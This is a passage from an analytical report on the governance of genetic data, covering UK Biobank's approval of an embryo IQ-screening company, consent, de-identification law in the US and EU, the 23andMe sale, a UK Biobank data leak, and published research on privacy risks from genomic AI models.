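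UK Biobank gave Heliospect access to its data in June 2023. The Guardian reported that Heliospect's application described better prediction of "complex traits" and did not mention embryo screening or IQ. Hope Not Hate's *Access to UK Biobank* (2024) gives the biobank's position that Heliospect gained access in the approved manner for embryo screening in the United States, and that this was "entirely consistent with our access conditions". The two accounts leave it unclear how much the biobank knew when it approved the application. Embryo screening with polygenic scores is not legal in the UK, so British volunteers' data was supporting a service that British clinics could not offer.

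"Health-related research" arguably includes the genetics of intelligence. UK Biobank tested its volunteers' memory and reasoning, which matter for the study of dementia. Genetic scores for schooling also help predict disease. A committee that refused every study of cognition would block some useful medical research.

Heliospect's service is much harder to fit under that phrase. UK Biobank told volunteers that the research it supports should help to prevent, diagnose and treat illness, and to promote "health throughout society". Choosing the embryo with the highest predicted IQ does not prevent or treat an illness, and a service that costs $50,000 each time is too expensive to promote anything throughout society. The volunteers' agreement can therefore cover research on intelligence without covering the product that a company builds from it.

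This would not necessarily make the biobank's conduct unlawful. Volunteers take part by consent, but UK Biobank processes their data on two other grounds that the UK GDPR allows: "legitimate interests" and the public interest in health and scientific research. Barn points out that the consent forms predate the GDPR and could leave volunteers believing that their signature has a legal force it lacks.

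Turning Heliospect away would also have achieved less than it seems, because once researchers publish the weights for a polygenic score, any company can use them without applying to a biobank. Barn also describes a researcher who obtained UK Biobank data in 2015 to study traits including height and cognitive ability, and who co-founded Genomic Prediction, an embryo-screening company. The company once offered to screen for "intellectual disability" but now tests only for disease risk.

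Barn suggests restricting some research for this reason, but admits that a committee can rarely foresee a harmful use when it approves a project. Barn also makes the more modest suggestion that UK Biobank write to all its participants now about the controversial uses. This would cost far less than seeking fresh consent, and people who objected could still withdraw from future studies.

The same undercover investigation recorded members of the Human Diversity Foundation, a group that promotes scientific racism, claiming to have UK Biobank data. UK Biobank denied this, saying that it had never approved any of the people named and does not use the file type they mentioned. It said they were probably discussing summary statistics, which anyone can download. In 2026, sellers advertised participants' data on Alibaba, which raised further doubts about the biobank's promise of secure storage and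 alarmed the National Data Guardian, who advises the government on the use of health data.

In its reply, the biobank also told participants that they had agreed to "health research in the public interest", which rules out findings that perpetuate stereotypes about groups. The words "in the public interest" appear in neither the 2006 form nor the 2010 leaflet. UK Biobank read the agreement strictly to exclude race science but loosely enough to admit a company that predicts the IQ of embryos, and volunteers have no say in which reading applies.

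### Relatives and children

Even a well-informed volunteer can consent only for themselves. Ramanan and colleagues cite an estimate that a database of 3 million Americans of European descent would include a third cousin or closer relative of 99% of people in that population. For behavioural predictions, close relatives matter more than distant ones.

The earlier figures for schooling give an estimate of how much one sibling's DNA reveals about another. Of the correlation of about 0.39 between a person's score and their schooling, roughly 0.22 comes from the person's own genes and the other 0.17 comes through the parents and family background, which siblings share. Siblings' scores have a correlation of about 0.5, so a sister's score should have a correlation of about (0.5 × 0.22) + 0.17 = 0.28 with her brother's schooling and explain about 8% of the variance. A sister who takes a test therefore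 reveals about half as much about her brother's schooling as his own DNA would, even though he has not consented.

Asking every relative for permission is unworkable because it would give a distant cousin or an estranged brother a veto over a woman's test for breast cancer risk. Ramanan and colleagues list among their principles that individuals own their genomes and control how others use them, but this is hard to reconcile with their own observation that relatives share much of the same DNA. If consent cannot protect relatives, protection has to come from limits on what holders may do with the data and on the decisions that others may base on it.

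A parent's consent for a child raises a different problem, because the child will one day be able to decide. Parents have to make medical decisions that cannot wait, such as whether to test a sick baby. Most behavioural research offers the child no comparable medical benefit, and the DNA data will still describe them at 40. Researchers can ask older children for their own agreement (assent) and ask again when they reach adulthood. But by then, the data may already have been used in published scores and trained models.

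The NIH-funded Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study recruited almost 12,000 American children aged 9 and 10 and collected their DNA, brain scans and test results. The New York Times has reported that fringe researchers obtained the children's data and used it in papers claiming that races differ genetically in intelligence. The NIH had already cut off a Cleveland State University professor's access to its genetic database for breaking the rules on data about another group of young people, which he had used to write about race and intelligence. The university dismissed him in 2022. Such sanctions may deter other academics, but they do little to deter people without university posts, and they do not remove papers already published.

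### Would finer choices help?

*Predicting* (Farmer, 2024) sets out a proposal for granular consent, which would let patients and research volunteers rule out particular uses of their genomic data, or sharing with particular organisations. The proposal comes from a joint project of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics. The British health department, the doctors' regulator and other bodies would draw up a standard set of options after a public consultation on what they should be.

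The proposal would give these refusals legal force through the "compatibility test" in UK data protection law. An organisation that wants to use sensitive data for a new purpose must show that the purpose is compatible with the one people originally agreed to. If someone had explicitly refused that use, the organisation would automatically fail the test. Farmer also wants organisations that hold genomic data to remain obliged to tell people about new uses of their data, even for research.

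For this to work at UK Biobank, the refusals would have to bind organisations that process data on grounds other than consent. Some refusals would also be easier to enforce than others. A biobank can readily honour "no commercial companies" because it knows who is applying. "No behavioural prediction" is harder, since even scientists find the line between medical and social traits ambiguous. "No embryo selection" would bind an applicant such as Heliospect, but not a company that used only published weights. To keep these volunteers' data out of those weights, the biobank would also have to withhold it from any study whose results could be used for embryo selection, which would leave few studies of complex traits that could include them.

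Critics reply that finer choices burden participants and damage the data. The burden is real, since the All of Us form already runs to 14 pages, and a long list of boxes to tick could leave people less informed if they stopped reading. Some participants also do not want this control, and would rather the biobank took responsibility for decisions and kept them informed.

Some evidence also supports the worry about damaged data. UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier and better educated than the average Briton, and some respond to its follow-up surveys much less than others. If volunteers had to opt in to every new study, those who replied would probably be even less typical. Groups with good reason to distrust researchers might refuse more often, and polygenic scores already work worst for people missing from the data.

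This objection applies mainly to asking people repeatedly. Under an opt-out system, data stays in place unless people object strongly enough to act, so the loss depends on how many do. An all-or-nothing choice can also drive people away. The Observer reported that in June 2021, after the government announced plans to collect GP records in a central database, more than a million people in England opted out of sharing their NHS data. The national opt-out covered research and planning in general, so people who disliked one scheme withheld their records from many others. Some of them might have stayed in if they could have refused only that scheme.

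*Conditional trust as a driver of public engagement in Korea's national project*, a survey-based study of plans for a national biobank, suggests a compromise in which the biobank would rely on broad consent for most research and go back to participants only for highly sensitive data, commercial uses or a significant change in how it uses the data. Predicting intelligence for a company that screens embryos would meet all three conditions. A biobank could also offer two or three opt-outs at enrolment, covering behavioural research and use by companies, without giving volunteers a long list of choices. How many volunteers would opt out is unknown. A trial that randomly assigned new recruits to a broad or a granular consent form could measure the refusals and any bias they caused.

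## How genetic datasets are reused, sold and leaked

People usually give their DNA to one organisation, but copies of the data often reach others. That organisation may share the data with researchers, another company may buy the organisation, or someone at a partner institution may offer a copy for sale. In the United States, each new holder's duties depend largely on whether the data still includes people's names.

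### Removing names in the United States

HIPAA, the health privacy law, gives hospitals and health insurers two ways to de-identify a patient's record. They can delete 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, phone numbers and full dates of birth, provided they know of no way to identify the patient from what remains. Or they can have a statistical expert certify that the risk of identification is very small. The list of identifiers doesn't mention DNA sequences, but it ends with a catch-all for any other unique characteristic, and a lawyer could argue that a genome is one. In practice, as Ramanan and colleagues explain, biobanks and research groups mostly work with genetic data that they consider de-identified, and HIPAA doesn't limit who can receive such data or what they pay for it.

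The Common Rule, the federal policy on research with human subjects, has a similar gap. It applies when scientists interact with the people they study, or use information from which they could readily identify those people. Under the rule, a scientist who receives DNA files with no names, and no key to the codes that replaced them, is not studying human subjects and needs neither consent nor approval from an ethics board. Officials left this gap open when they revised the rule in 2017, but told federal agencies to reconsider what "identifiable" means at least every four years.

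A company could therefore buy a hospital's patient files, with names removed, and use them to study behaviour without asking the patients, unless state law or the sales contract forbids it.

### Tracing a genome without a name

As few as 30 DNA variants can be enough to single someone out. If a variant has two equally common versions, a quarter of people have no copies of a given version, half have one and a quarter have two. Two strangers therefore match at that variant with probability 0.25² + 0.5² + 0.25² = 0.375. The probability that they match at 30 such variants, all inherited independently, is 0.375³⁰, or about 1 in 6 trillion, and the world has only about 8 billion people. A consumer test reads hundreds of thousands of variants, so its results can belong to only one person or a set of identical twins.

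Identifying the person behind a unique DNA file requires a second record that links the DNA to a name. Relatives often supply that record, as in the Golden State Killer case. Some genealogy websites accept DNA files from other companies and list the members who share long stretches of DNA with the new file. The amount shared suggests how close the relationship is. First cousins share about 12.5% of their DNA on average, and third cousins share under 1%. Research files often still include the person's sex, age and region, which narrow down the candidates in the family tree.

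When someone requests a copy of their own genomic data, the organisation that provides it may also disclose sensitive information about their family, according to the ICO's *Regulatory issues*.

No one knows how often people trace research volunteers for hostile reasons. A committee that reviewed security at UK Biobank (2026) complained of "a lack of hard evidence and probabilistic rigour" on the risk, and recommended new research that accounts for the next generation of AI models.

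### The European test

The GDPR treats data as personal if it relates to someone who can be identified, and it does not cover anonymous data. It has no list of identifiers to delete. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, published draft guidance on how to tell personal from anonymous data, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The board considers people identifiable, even without a name, if they can be distinguished from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently.

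Whether data counts as personal can depend on who holds it. The EDPB gives the example of a hospital that sends extracts from patient records to an independent research institute. The extracts remain personal data for the hospital because it can match them to its patients. If the institute has only an insignificant chance of identifying the patients by any means it is reasonably likely to use, the extracts are anonymous in its hands and the GDPR does not apply to its work.

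*It's all 'relative'* (Chatzitheodorou, 2026) replaces the patient records in this example with whole genomes. The institute has no key and no access to hospital records, but a patient may still be identifiable through a relative's DNA that neither organisation holds. The draft does not address whether such a patient counts as identifiable. The answer determines whether the institute needs a legal basis for its work, whether it must report a breach, and whether it can deposit the genomes in an open repository.

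Several parts of the draft suggest that genomes will rarely qualify as anonymous. The EDPB does not equate a contract that forbids re-identification with a legal ban, because the parties can change or ignore the contract. If a holder is likely to pass the data to someone who could identify the patients, the data is personal for both. The board also expects AI agents to make re-identification cheaper, and says that anonymous data can become personal again. For a genome, this could happen when a patient's cousin joins a genealogy website, even if the institute has done nothing new.

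The EDPB proposes three technical checks. A dataset is safely anonymous if it contains no combination of details unique to one person, if nobody can link its records to the same people elsewhere, and if nobody can draw specific and meaningful conclusions about an individual from it. LexBlog's *EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) notes that detailed genomic profiles are especially vulnerable on the first check, and that public genetic databases matter for the second. By the arithmetic above, 30 common variants are enough to fail the first check. A dataset that fails a check may still be anonymous, but its holder must then investigate whether someone could single people out.

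The third check matters most for behavioural predictions. The EDPB describes a bank that learns from anonymised loan records which kinds of people tend not to repay, then applies that pattern to a new applicant. The conclusion about the applicant is personal data, but the old records can still be anonymous because the bank has learned a general pattern from them. The same reasoning probably applies to the weights in a polygenic score. If a company uses the weights to score a new person's DNA, that person has rights over the result, but the volunteers whose data produced the weights may have no say in how the company uses those weights.

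Following a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, the EDPB says that an organisation collecting personal data must tell people who will receive it, even if the data will be anonymous to the recipient. In the US, HIPAA imposes no such duty for de-identified data. The EDPB's consultation closed at the end of October 2026, and its final text may differ.

### 23andMe's breach and sale

In 2023, a hacker got into about 14,000 23andMe accounts by trying passwords stolen from other websites. Many of these customers had switched on a feature that displays the profiles of genetic relatives, which the hacker used to copy details of millions of other people. Ramanan and colleagues report that the hacker mainly targeted people of Chinese and Ashkenazi Jewish descent. Most of the victims lost no DNA files, but 23andMe warned some of the customers whose accounts the hacker had entered that the breach had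 exposed their raw genetic data. Ramanan and colleagues therefore appear to be wrong in stating that the hacker obtained none.

23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. It had told customers in its privacy policy that their data could pass to a new owner in a bankruptcy or sale. No federal law let them block the transfer, though the court appointed an ombudsman to report on their privacy. Regeneron, a drug company, won the first auction with a $256 million bid. TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit led by 23andMe's founder Anne Wojcicki, then offered $305 million. More than two dozen states sued, arguing that 23andMe needed each customer's express consent before it could sell their genetic data. The court approved the sale to TTAM in June, and the nonprofit took over in July.

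TTAM promised to follow the existing privacy policy and honour deletion requests. Customers could delete their accounts, ask the company to destroy their saliva samples and withdraw from future research. 23andMe's interim chief executive told Congress in June 2025 that about 1.9 million customers, or some 15%, had asked for their data to be deleted since the bankruptcy filing.

Deleting data prevented only its future use. The company could not withdraw data from finished studies, and the law required its laboratories to keep some records. A customer who left in 2025 could not remove their contribution to the schooling score that Okbay and colleagues published in 2022.

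If a new owner later weakened the privacy policy, the main federal remedy would be the ban on deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission used it in 2023 against 1Health.io, a testing company also known as Vitagene. Ramanan and colleagues report that the commission accused the company of leaving genetic data unsecured, misleading customers about deletion and changing its privacy policy retroactively. The $75,000 penalty would hardly deter a company that had paid hundreds of millions of dollars for a database.

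The bankruptcy prompted several bills in Congress. In 2025 senators proposed the Don't Sell My DNA Act, which would require customers' written consent before a bankrupt company could sell their genetic data. A broader bill, the Health Information Privacy Reform Act, would extend HIPAA-like duties to companies that HIPAA does not cover. A Senate committee approved it unanimously in July 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual & Digital Health Digest* (2026). It could close much of the gap for consumer testing, but committee approval is only an early step. A group of states has also reached an $18 million settlement with 23andMe.

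### What state laws add

Many states have passed genetic privacy laws aimed at consumer testing companies. Ramanan and colleagues find that these laws have similar provisions, which let customers have their data and samples deleted and require companies to get consent before transferring data to someone else. California's law, in force since 2022, requires separate consent for keeping a sample, for using the data for anything beyond the test and for passing the data to another company. It also restricts disclosure of the data to insurers and employers.

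These laws generally do not apply to de-identified data, so they have the same weakness as HIPAA. In many states, including California, only public officials can enforce them. The Illinois law is an important exception. It covers genetic testing more broadly, requires written permission before anyone discloses a person's test results, and lets individuals sue for $2,500 for a negligent violation or $15,000 for an intentional one.

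The Illinois law has proved less useful when one company buys another. After the investment firm Blackstone bought Ancestry in 2020, two customers sued under the law. In *Bridges v. Blackstone* (2023), a federal appeals court dismissed the case, holding that an ordinary corporate takeover does not by itself show that anyone disclosed the customers' results.

In February 2025 Tempus, a Chicago company that applies AI to medical data, completed its purchase of Ambry Genetics for about $600 million. Ambry tests patients for inherited risks of cancer and other diseases. Tempus sells tests to doctors and licenses de-identified patient data to drug companies. When one healthcare provider buys another, HIPAA allows the acquired provider to transfer its patients' records to the buyer. The buyer can then de-identify the records and train models on them. Federal law doesn't require new consent from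 patients for the transfer or the later use.

An Illinois patient who objected to AI training on Ambry's data would probably need evidence of a disclosure, such as identifiable results passing to Tempus or one of its customers. The case would be much harder if Tempus removed the names first. The risk of behavioural prediction is lower than with consumer tests, because a test of selected cancer genes covers too few variants to produce a useful score for schooling.

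### UK Biobank's data on a Chinese marketplace

In April 2026 an anonymous researcher, apparently based in China, emailed UK Biobank to report that someone was selling its participants' data on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank searched the site and found two more listings. According to Hallam (2026), in *UK*, one of the three offered data on 500,000 people, which would be the entire cohort.

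All three listings led back to Chinese hospitals with approved research projects. At the Second Xiangya Hospital, a postgraduate from outside the project had used a registered colleague's login. At Tongji Hospital, a temporary employee had done the same. UK Biobank linked the remaining listing to a project involving Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital and the China-Japan Union Hospital. It banned the institutions and researchers involved. Alibaba removed the listings, with support from the British and Chinese governments. UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data, but its committee admits it had limited opportunity to verify this independently.

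When UK Biobank first admitted researchers in 2012, they downloaded data to their own computers and promised to delete it when their project ended. In 2020 the biobank introduced an online platform where researchers could analyse data without downloading it, and in 2024 it made the platform compulsory for almost everyone. But researchers could still download the results of their analyses, and nobody checked what those downloads contained. The people behind the listings altered participants' data and exported it this way.

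UK Biobank closed the platform after the incident. The committee said the platform should stay closed until staff could check downloads by hand, with an automated system to follow in early 2027. BioNews' *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* reports that a phased reopening was due to start in September 2026. A significant number of research groups still hold copies they downloaded under the old system, which the biobank plans to recover. It can audit these groups, but an audit cannot prove that nobody kept another copy.

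In a comment to the Science Media Centre, one expert praised the investigating committee for examining the whole chain of failures instead of only the immediate cause. The campaign group medConfidential complains in *Biobank's assurances get broken yet again* that the committee did not publish how many researchers had used the download function, or for what data. This omission matters because these listings may not be the only leak. The Guardian had reported about a month earlier that UK Biobank data had repeatedly appeared online, according to PHG Foundation's *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean*.

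UK Biobank has stressed that the data was de-identified, meaning it contained no names, addresses, dates of birth or NHS numbers. This reduces the danger considerably, but people can still be singled out from a table with many details about each of them. In its draft, the EDPB advises organisations not to call data "de-identified" if people can still be identified. The draft does not bind UK Biobank, since Britain has left the EU, but the advice is sensible. The incident also supports the EDPB's doubts about contracts, because every institution involved had signed an agreement that forbade what happened.

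Ian Murray, the minister who reported the incident to Parliament, called it "an unacceptable abuse" of the charity's data. In *2026 Statement on UK Biobank Data*, Murray (2026) also pointed out that participants had explicitly agreed to share their data with researchers around the world. That agreement justifies giving approved scientists in China access to the data, but not letting them take it away unchecked.

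### New British rules and trained models

The Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), published in July, is guidance for government-funded holders of human genomic data. It covers how they should decide who gets access, how researchers should use the data, and what to consider when an application comes from abroad. The Health Research Authority's *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) highlights the guidance's reliance on secure data environments, online platforms from which researchers cannot freely remove data. The guidance also follows the "Five Safes", a checklist covering people, project, setting, data and outputs. UK Biobank had failed on outputs. Because the guidance is for government-funded holders, it does not cover commercial testing companies.

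Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues that oversight should continue after a biobank approves a project, and that institutions should be accountable for what happens to the data later. The Xianyu case supports this, since all three projects had passed initial review.

Trained AI models make output checks harder because a model can be useful to other scientists but may also retain traces of the people in its training data. Genomics England, a government-owned company that holds genomes from NHS patients, does not let researchers export models trained in its secure environment. Its *Current ruleset on the subject of trained Machine Learning models* allows them to train a model there and export suitable results.

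UK Biobank is more permissive. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* allows researchers to share or license a trained model unless it could reproduce data on individual participants or substitute for that data. Researchers must also return the model's learned parameters to the biobank and may not feed participants' data into public generative AI systems. Sharing lets other scientists build on the work, but the researchers themselves decide whether their model is safe to share. UK Biobank similarly trusted researchers with downloaded data, and what happened in April 2026 gives it good reason to test the models itself.

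Once a model leaves the researcher's control, neither set of rules requires it to serve the purpose for which volunteers gave their data. UK Biobank lets researchers license a model on terms that they "see reasonably fit".

### Limits on sending genetic data abroad

Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has barred Americans from letting people or companies tied to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela access genomic data on more than 100 Americans. The rule exempts some activities, including federally funded research and certain clinical trials. A separate 2024 law bars data brokers from selling Americans' genetic data to foreign adversaries.

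The Justice Department's rule applies even if the data is de-identified or encrypted. The US government therefore treats de-identified genomes as dangerous if a foreign rival obtains them, while its health privacy law lets an American company buy the same files freely. These positions can be consistent, because a foreign intelligence service has more means of tracing people than most companies do, but the rule still undermines the idea that removing names makes a genome harmless.

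China and Russia also limit foreign access to genetic material and data. Xinhua's *China issues revised rules on management of human genetic resources* (2026) reports that foreigners may not collect or store Chinese genetic material in the country or send it abroad. Foreign scientists must work with a Chinese institution, and joint projects need government approval. RIA Novosti's *Закон по обеспечению защиты генетических данных россиян вступил в силу* (2026) reports that since September 2026 Russian law has banned the transfer of genetic data from population studies to foreign people and companies. It still allows transfers for purposes such as treating a particular patient or developing medicines.

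These rules mainly protect national interests. Their only effect on a Chinese company that wanted to score job applicants in China would be to give it a larger share of the data. They may also slow efforts to make polygenic scores work outside European populations, because each new restriction makes it harder to combine data from different countries.

### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that took effect in March 2025, will require hospitals and other holders of health data to make it available for reuse for approved purposes. The main rules on reuse apply from 2029, and those on genetic data from 2031. Researchers and companies will apply to a public body in each country for access, and will analyse any data on individuals inside a secure environment. People can opt out, and member states may add stricter safeguards for genetic data.

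The approved purposes include scientific research related to health or care, and the regulation explicitly includes training and testing algorithms in this category. It bans using the data for advertising, to make decisions that harm the people it describes, to refuse someone a job, or to exclude them from insurance or credit or charge them more for it.

Unlike HIPAA, this approach regulates how people use the data as well as whether it has names attached. A company could get permission to train a model of depression risk, but it could not look up the people in the dataset and raise their insurance premiums.

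The ban is less certain to help people outside the dataset. Suppose a company trains a model on European health records and sells it to an employer, who applies it to DNA that a job applicant supplies. The employer has never handled the records, so the ban on using them in hiring may not apply. The regulation also forbids developing products that may harm individuals or society, but its examples are products such as illicit drugs and tobacco. The national bodies that grant permits will have to decide whether a genetic score for intelligence belongs in the same category.

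## What a trained model keeps of the people it was trained on

A secure research platform can stop scientists from downloading DNA files, but their results have to leave the platform to be useful. A GWAS produces statistics, such as how common each variant is among the participants and how strongly it is linked with a trait. Training a neural network produces weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network does with new data. A trained network can also convert a stretch of DNA into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the sequence for use in other programs.

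Statistics, weights and embeddings can all hold traces of a person's genome, though none of them is a copy of it. Statistics can reveal that someone took part in a study, and weights can sometimes reproduce sequences from the training data. An embedding can reveal the DNA of the person it describes, even if the network wasn't trained on that person's data.

### Pooled statistics

In 2008 Nils Homer and colleagues showed how to detect one person's DNA in a mixture when it made up only 0.1% of the total. The same reasoning can be used to tell whether a person's DNA was included in a genome-wide association study (GWAS) from the study's published averages. Nemecek, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* that the finding led the NIH to restrict public access to such statistics.

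Anyone who tries this must already have the person's DNA. They compare it, variant by variant, with the study's averages and with those of the general population. If the person took part, their DNA has shifted the study's averages very slightly towards their own. Suppose one version of a variant makes up 40% of all copies in the population. A participant with two copies of it raises its frequency in a study of 1,000 people by about 0.06 percentage points, while chance typically moves the figure by about 1.1 points. A single variant reveals almost nothing, but the small shifts add up across the genome while the chance differences tend to cancel out.

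Measured in standard deviations of the chance variation, the combined signal is roughly:

signal ≈ √(m ÷ n)

Here m is the number of independently inherited variants and n is the number of participants. With 50,000 variants and 1,000 participants, the signal is about 7, which is easy to detect. With 3 million participants, as in the schooling study by Okbay and colleagues, it falls to about 0.13. Someone comparing a participant with a non-participant would then correctly identify the participant only about 54% of the time. The weights of a polygenic score cannot reveal more than the statistics used to calculate them, so a schooling score from a study of that size reveals almost nothing about any one participant.

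The harm also depends on the study. If the averages come from a group of people with schizophrenia, a match reveals a diagnosis, whereas a match with the schooling study would reveal only that someone took part.

In 2018 the NIH made most of these statistics public again, except where the institution that supplied the data marked them as sensitive. A draft policy from December 2025 (NIH, 2025) would keep individual genomes under controlled access, which means that researchers must apply and agree to conditions, but it suggests that pooled results typically need no such control. This is reasonable for very large studies but riskier for a study of a few hundred patients. The draft does list stigmatising traits among the reasons to consider restricting other data.

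### Memorisation in neural networks

Weights are harder to interpret than averages, so researchers test networks for memorisation. Nemecek and colleagues planted 100 random 64-letter sequences among 1,000 ordinary training sequences, with each planted sequence appearing 1, 5, 10 or 20 times. They trained four genomic language models on the combined data, then gave each model the start of a planted sequence and checked whether it could supply the rest. Because the sequences were random, a model was very unlikely to complete one correctly unless it had memorised it.

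The models differed greatly in how many of the planted sequences they returned. Evo, by far the largest with 7 billion weights, returned every planted sequence in all three sets of real DNA, including those that appeared only once. DNABERT-2 returned 12–15%, however often a sequence appeared. A small network that the team built for comparison returned 8–12% of the sequences that appeared once and 88–100% of those that appeared 20 times. Models trained on text are also more likely to return passages that are repeated in their training data.

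A model can look safe on one test and not on another. DNABERT-2 returned few planted sequences, but it predicted them much more confidently than new ones, so its weights held information about them. The team also tried membership inference, working out whether a given sequence was in the training data. Given one sequence from the training data and one from outside it, their method would pick the training sequence 70–79% of the time, depending on the model and the data, compared with 50% by chance.

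The design exaggerates the danger in one respect, because the 900 planted copies made up almost half of the training sequences. The rest came from bacteria, yeast, a public benchmark and a random generator, and none came from an identifiable person's genome. Evo's perfect score on sequences that appeared only once is harder to dismiss. The small training set is also realistic for some medical uses. Nemecek and colleagues cite research on text models in which membership inference barely beat guessing when the training set was very large, but remained a threat to models adapted on small, specialised sets. A hospital that adapted a general model on data from a few hundred patients would face the higher risk.

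A model that nobody has tampered with can also output sequences from its training data. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models*, tested a released version of Evo 2, a model trained on public genomes from all domains of life. They looked for DNA from plasmids (small loops of DNA found mainly in bacteria) and from viruses that infect bacteria. Of 888 candidate groups of outputs, 85 contained at least 500 letters that matched the training data almost exactly. A stricter test left 22. Related viruses share much of their DNA, so the model could have produced some matches without storing that sequence. When the team excluded matches that a near-identical relative could explain, 11 remained, and a tougher cut-off left 4.

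This problem would be much worse with human DNA. Two people differ at roughly one letter in a thousand, so a typical stretch of 500 letters matches a huge number of people. To expose someone, a model would have to reproduce a rare variant or an unusual combination of common ones. Mao and colleagues did not look for either.

*Biologically-Informed Hybrid Membership Inference Attacks on Generative Genomic Models* (Belfiore, Passerat-Palmbach and Usynin, 2025) describes networks trained to generate synthetic genetic profiles. The training data were the chromosome 22 variants of 2,504 real people in the 1000 Genomes Project, a public collection of genomes from around the world. Around 95% of the variants generated by GPT-2, an older OpenAI text model adapted for the task, also appeared in the training data. This does not show that GPT-2 copied individuals, because many people share the same common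 variants and the model produced nearly the same list for every synthetic person.

Membership inference nevertheless worked better, on average, against GPT-2 than against a network about a tenth of its size, although results varied from run to run. The smaller network memorised almost nothing, but it also generated variants on the wrong chromosomes, so it may have been more private partly because it had learned less.

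These experiments show that large networks can store long sequences exactly, and that a developer cannot rule this out with a single test. None of the experiments recovered an identifiable person's DNA from a released model. Today's scores for schooling and intelligence are weighted sums, so memorisation matters for behavioural prediction mainly if neural networks replace them.

### Rebuilding DNA from embeddings

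A hospital that wants outside help with an analysis could send embeddings instead of DNA sequences to try to keep its patients' genetic data private. Kreuer, Ouaari and Pfeifer (2026), in *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?*, tested how well this works with DNABERT-2, Evo 2 and Nucleotide Transformer v2. They converted each short stretch of DNA into one averaged list of 768 to 4,096 numbers, depending on the model. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the DNA letters from these numbers, using the public human reference genome, which combines DNA from several anonymous donors.

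At 15 letters, Evo 2's reconstructions were almost perfect. At 100 letters, Evo 2's and Nucleotide Transformer's were about 67% similar to the original, and DNABERT-2's were about 51% similar. Random letters are between 34% and 44% similar to the original.

The team then took 1,000 people from the 1000 Genomes Project and tried to work out whose embeddings they had. The table gives the number of 25-letter stretches at which the team picked the right person at least 99% of the time. The team chose the "variable" stretches because they contain a common variant.

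| Model | Variable stretches, positions known | Random stretches, positions known | Variable stretches, positions unknown | Random stretches, positions unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | 32 | 512 | 64 | 2,048 |
| Nucleotide Transformer v2 | 32 | 512 | 128 | 2,048 |
| DNABERT-2 | 256 | 4,096 | not reached | not reached |

Thirty-two stretches of 25 letters total 800 of the about 3 billion letters in one copy of the genome. About 30 common variants are enough to single out one person in the world, so converting the DNA to embeddings hid very little. Even DNABERT-2's poor reconstructions identified people once the team combined enough of them.

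Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a real breach, because it identified individuals using models that anyone can download. But the team already had the genomes of all 1,000 candidates and knew that the right person was among them. A real attacker would need a large DNA database and a hospital's embeddings. Kreuer and colleagues cite research projects that use short averaged embeddings, but no services that release patients' embeddings, and they did not test any defences. Still, an organisation that shares embeddings should treat them as genetic data about the people they describe.

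### Who may share a model

The NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025), a notice to researchers who use its controlled-access data, sets the strictest American rule on sharing models. It classes a generative model trained on that data, including the weights, as a "data derivative", so the model falls under much the same restrictions as the data. Researchers may train such a model if the NIH has approved the use, but they may share it only with collaborators who also have approval. They may not keep the model after the project closes, though they can apply to renew the project. They also may not paste the data into a public AI tool.

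Two months later the NIH described the ban as a temporary pause. Its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) gave memorisation and leaks as the reason and asked for comments on how to prevent them. The agency promised further guidance but appears not to have issued it, so the pause has now lasted about 20 months. The draft policy of December 2025 does not settle the matter either. In response to the draft, the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) urged the agency to support reproducible AI development within controlled-access environments.

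The pause hinders research, because other scientists cannot check or build on a model that its makers must delete. It also covers only generative models. A network that predicts exam results from DNA generates no sequences, so the notice does not clearly apply to it, although Nemecek and colleagues note that membership inference also works on ordinary predictive models. The NIH based the pause on the risk of a leak and did not consider what a model predicts, so the notice would not restrict a leak-proof model of intelligence.

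British research bodies have different rules on sharing trained models. UK LLC, which runs a secure environment for data from long-running population studies, allows no AI models in or out. Genomics England bans the export of trained models but is reviewing that ban. UK Biobank is more permissive, but it still forbids sharing any model that can generate participant-level data, even if that data is synthetic. A researcher who trained a model like Belfiore and colleagues' on UK Biobank data therefore could not share it, however little it had memorised.

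### When a model counts as anonymous in Europe

The GDPR applies to a trained model only if the model itself contains personal data. In December 2024, at the request of Ireland's regulator, the EDPB said in Opinion 28/2024 that regulators must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. The board disagreed with some AI developers, who had argued that weights are just numbers and so are always anonymous.

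Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two risks are insignificant. One is that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set from the model, including by statistical inference. The other is that the model's answers to queries could reveal such data, whether or not the user was looking for it. The assessment must cover all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The board expects developers to document their tests against known attacks, including membership inference and reconstruction.

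A polygenic score from 3 million people would probably pass the opinion's test. A version of Evo that a hospital had adapted to its patients would probably fail if it returned their sequences as readily as it returned the planted ones. Cases between these are harder to judge, such as a model on which membership inference succeeds 70–79% of the time. That is well above chance, but someone who used it to claim that a particular person was in the data would often be wrong. The opinion sets no numerical threshold.

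It also covers unlawfully trained models. A regulator can order the developer to erase the data or, if that is not enough, the model. But if the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later use, even if the training broke the law. This is a significant gap for behavioural predictions. A company could train a model to score people's likely schooling, using DNA it had no right to use. If the model's weights were anonymous, the people whose DNA it used would have no claim under the GDPR over what others did with the score.

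The board's draft guidelines of July 2026 could change how this test works in practice. If regulators treat models as the draft treats datasets, the same model could be personal data for a hospital that still has the training files and anonymous for a company that downloads only the weights. A developer would also have to repeat its tests, because a model that resisted every attack in 2024 might not resist newer ones in 2026.

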